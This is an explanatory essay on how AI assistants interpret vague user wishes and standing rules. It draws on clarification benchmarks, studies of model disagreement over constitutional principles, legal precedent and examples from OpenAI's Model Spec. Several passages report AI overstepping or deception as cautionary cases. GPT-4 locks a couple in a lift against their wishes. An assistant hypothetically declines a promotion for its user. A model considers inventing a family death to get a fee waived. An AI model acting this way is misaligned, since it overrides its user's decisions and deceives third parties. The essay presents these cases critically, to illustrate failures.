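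In *PersonaCUABench*, agents that asked about a missing requirement often still failed to meet it. On information tasks, they met it in 10 of 33 cases after asking, compared with 61% of cases when the original request included the same requirements. On action tasks, they met it in 14 of 20 cases after asking. On the same task, cases with a question went better than cases without one for four models and worse for five. These comparisons are not a fair test of whether asking helps, because agents asked more often on harder tasks.

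In the same benchmark, 9% of answers conflicted with the task, and cases with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

People also leave things out of their replies. Tang and colleagues collected 79 sessions from 19 people and compared them with sessions in which a language model played the user. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of human replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of simulated replies. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and it suggests that tests with simulated users can make asking look more useful than it is.

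Suppose the same percentages applied to the assistant's decisive question, and the assistant learned nothing from a reply without the key fact. The expected loss from asking would then be 1 for the question plus 43% of the original loss of 5, or 3.15. With the simulated user it would be only 1.35. Asking is still better than acting at once in both cases, but a single question would often not be enough.

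*AM-Bench* estimates the benefit of asking for clarification without relying on replies. Whenever an agent asked, the researchers replaced its result with the average result of the same system on the same task with full instructions. This is generous because it assumes that the agent gets a complete answer and uses it perfectly. Even so, most violations of unclear or unstated constraints remained, probably because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to ask about it. The main gains were in work that agents had left unfinished. How often agents asked varied more with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and context, than with the model itself. A company can therefore change how often its assistant asks without training a new model.

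The calendar assistant could start with a short list of common constraints, covering money, place, working hours and who must not find out about the job search. The list would bring up some constraints that neither the user nor the assistant would otherwise think to mention.

### One rule, several readings

A user who has answered a few questions may want to turn the answers into a standing rule, such as "Protect my family time". Different models, or the same model on different days, can interpret such a rule differently.

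He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give an extreme example. They asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. Later, under the same laws, it let them out after deciding that continued confinement might do more harm than good.

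To measure such disagreement, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution and rewrote them as rules about a single response. They took their test cases from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether each response complied with a rule. If a share p of the judges say that it does, the disagreement is the entropy of the split:

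disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the five models' votes is 0 bits when all five agree, 0.72 when one dissents, and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Two of those rules, including one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", had dissent in over 85% of conversations.

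One of the five most disputed rules told a model to minimise assumptions about the user that the conversation didn't explicitly support. An assistant would need this rule to handle a vague wish, but the models disagreed about what counts as an assumption. All five models also tended to interpret rules broadly, though they interpreted some more narrowly. Under a broad interpretation of "Protect my family time", an assistant might decline a promotion, while under a narrow one it would only block out dinner.

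He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from American law. The first fixes the method of interpretation, as courts do when they agree to follow the text closely or to look for its purpose. The five judges applied the five most disputed rules to 5,000 conversations, once with no guidance and once with each of 12 such methods. Disagreement was at or near its highest without guidance. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about the rule on assumptions, but only a few did so for the rule on humanity's benefit.

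The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced less disagreement. They used a different set of five rules and a different panel, in which one model followed each of the 12 methods in turn. They then tested the new wordings on the same 5,000 conversations.

| Before | After | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
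| "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." | "Your response must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity." | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruel treatment | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |

With 12 readings, a disagreement score of 0.413 is about what would result if one reading differed from the other 11 in every conversation. The new score of 0.033 is what would result if that happened in about 8% of conversations.

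The second and third rows show one way to reduce disagreement, which is to turn a requirement into a prohibition. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader might say it breaks the old rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. However, a response that stays neutral about torture might also comply with the new rule, which whoever wrote the old one may not have wanted. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning in the revisions the researchers selected.

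He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among readers doesn't guarantee that a rule expresses what its writer intended. The rewriting used only one judge model, so the results also don't show that different models would agree on the new wording.

The assistant's user could do something similar by replacing "Protect my family time" with "Decline meetings that start after five on days when my daughter is home." Every reader would apply the new rule in much the same way, but it doesn't cover calls at breakfast, which the vaguer rule arguably did. He et al. note that lawmakers face the same trade-off, because a precise rule adapts badly to situations its authors didn't foresee.

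### Learning a rule from decided cases

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a judge starts with the rules in statutes and constitutions, then looks at how earlier judges applied them. A rule's meaning becomes clearer as courts apply it to varied cases and deal with its ambiguities. When several interpretations fit the earlier cases equally well, the judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy and gives reasons that guide later judges.

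An assistant could treat its user's decisions as this kind of precedent. Suppose the user declined a status meeting at half past five but took a call at the same hour from a colleague whose project was collapsing. These two decisions clarify "Protect my family time" more than a longer definition might. But they fit at least two rules, because the user may make exceptions for emergencies or only for that colleague. Learning from choices generally has this ambiguity, which is why the judge's reasons matter. The assistant could ask, "Was that because it was urgent?" and record the answer beside the decision.

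He et al. point out that lawmakers leave behind documents that help courts work out what a statute was for, but the constitutions used to train AI systems have no equivalent.

The comparison with law is limited because precedent binds judges partly so that they treat different people alike, while an assistant has one user, who can overrule an old decision at any time. For example, a user who took urgent calls in March shouldn't have to justify refusing them in June.

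### What OpenAI leaves to judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec combines written rules with worked examples, much as courts combine statutes with cases. Under the October 2026 version, a model should serve what people value, and OpenAI treats their instructions as usually the clearest signal of those values. The model should also consider an instruction's purpose and use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

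The idea that models should ask users what they want is older. The April 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

According to Mowshowitz, the new version gives more guidance on ambiguous requests. A model should cover all the likely meanings if it can. It should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection, or when an opportunity has come up that they might want. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction as the user's decision. So an assistant that expects its user to regret a promotion may say so, but may not decline the job for them.

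Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, gives an example of how a model should interpret a standing instruction. A user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and then asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask. The instruction doesn't mention classes, so the model has to recognise that it was meant to prevent impulse orders. Similarly, an assistant told to keep Sundays free should question a Sunday budget meeting but not a family lunch.

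OpenAI is stricter when a model acts for someone. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose clear limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user better. A vague instruction doesn't give it more authority. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the model learns that the airline waives the fee only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and should instead report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

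An assistant helping a user find a calmer job could propose similar limits. It might offer to contact three employers within two weeks, without telling the user's current employer or agreeing to any salary. The user can approve this quickly, and it covers constraints they might not have thought to state.

The model may also use past conversations as evidence of what a person wants, but with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a model shouldn't assume someone wants a one-sided view just because they would probably like to hear it. For example, someone who has complained about their manager for weeks should still get a fair account of the reasons to stay in their job.

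The document doesn't set a numerical threshold for when a question is worth asking, and perhaps it couldn't, since interruptions bother some people more than others. Mowshowitz criticises many of its new examples because several considerations point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The flight example fits that description, because almost everyone would agree that the model shouldn't lie about a death. The choice between the shorter week and the promotion is much harder, since either could be right and only the user can say which.

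### Whether repeated questions steer people

Asking many questions could also change what people want. If people partly construct their preferences while answering, an assistant that keeps asking about a four-day week may produce a wish for one. The expected-loss calculation can't distinguish a user who wanted the shorter week all along from one who was nudged into it and now says they want it, so the assistant counts its loss as zero in both cases.

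Several of the preference experiments support the worry. Lichtenstein and Slovic talked most of the students they interviewed into changing an answer, and some people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study relied increasingly on one feature over repeated sessions, though perhaps only because they were tired. People also tend to agree with a chatbot's summary of what they said, so a question that starts with "So you'd like..." is probably the riskiest kind.

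People can resist, though. Two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students refused to change their answers, and some of the students in Guven and colleagues' study skipped an AI interviewer's questions. None of these studies followed people whose own assistant questioned them for months, so they can't show how large the effect would be in daily use.

An assistant that doesn't ask questions also influences its user, perhaps less noticeably. If it quietly declines the promotion because it guesses that its user wants a calmer life, the user loses the promotion without being consulted. A question at least gives the user a chance to object. The assistant should therefore ask fewer, better questions, and ask about facts before wishes. A question is less likely to sway what people say about their monthly mortgage payment than whether they say they want Fridays off. Factual answers can still be swayed,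 since in one survey the order in which the amounts were listed changed what people said they earned.

The assistant can also check whether the way it presents the plans is steering the user's choice. It could list the three plans in a random order with "none of these" as a fourth choice, then ask again a few weeks later in a different order. If the user picks whichever plan came first both times, the assistant has learned very little about what they want. It could then suggest something easy to reverse, such as taking four Fridays as holiday, and ask the employer for more time to decide on the promotion.
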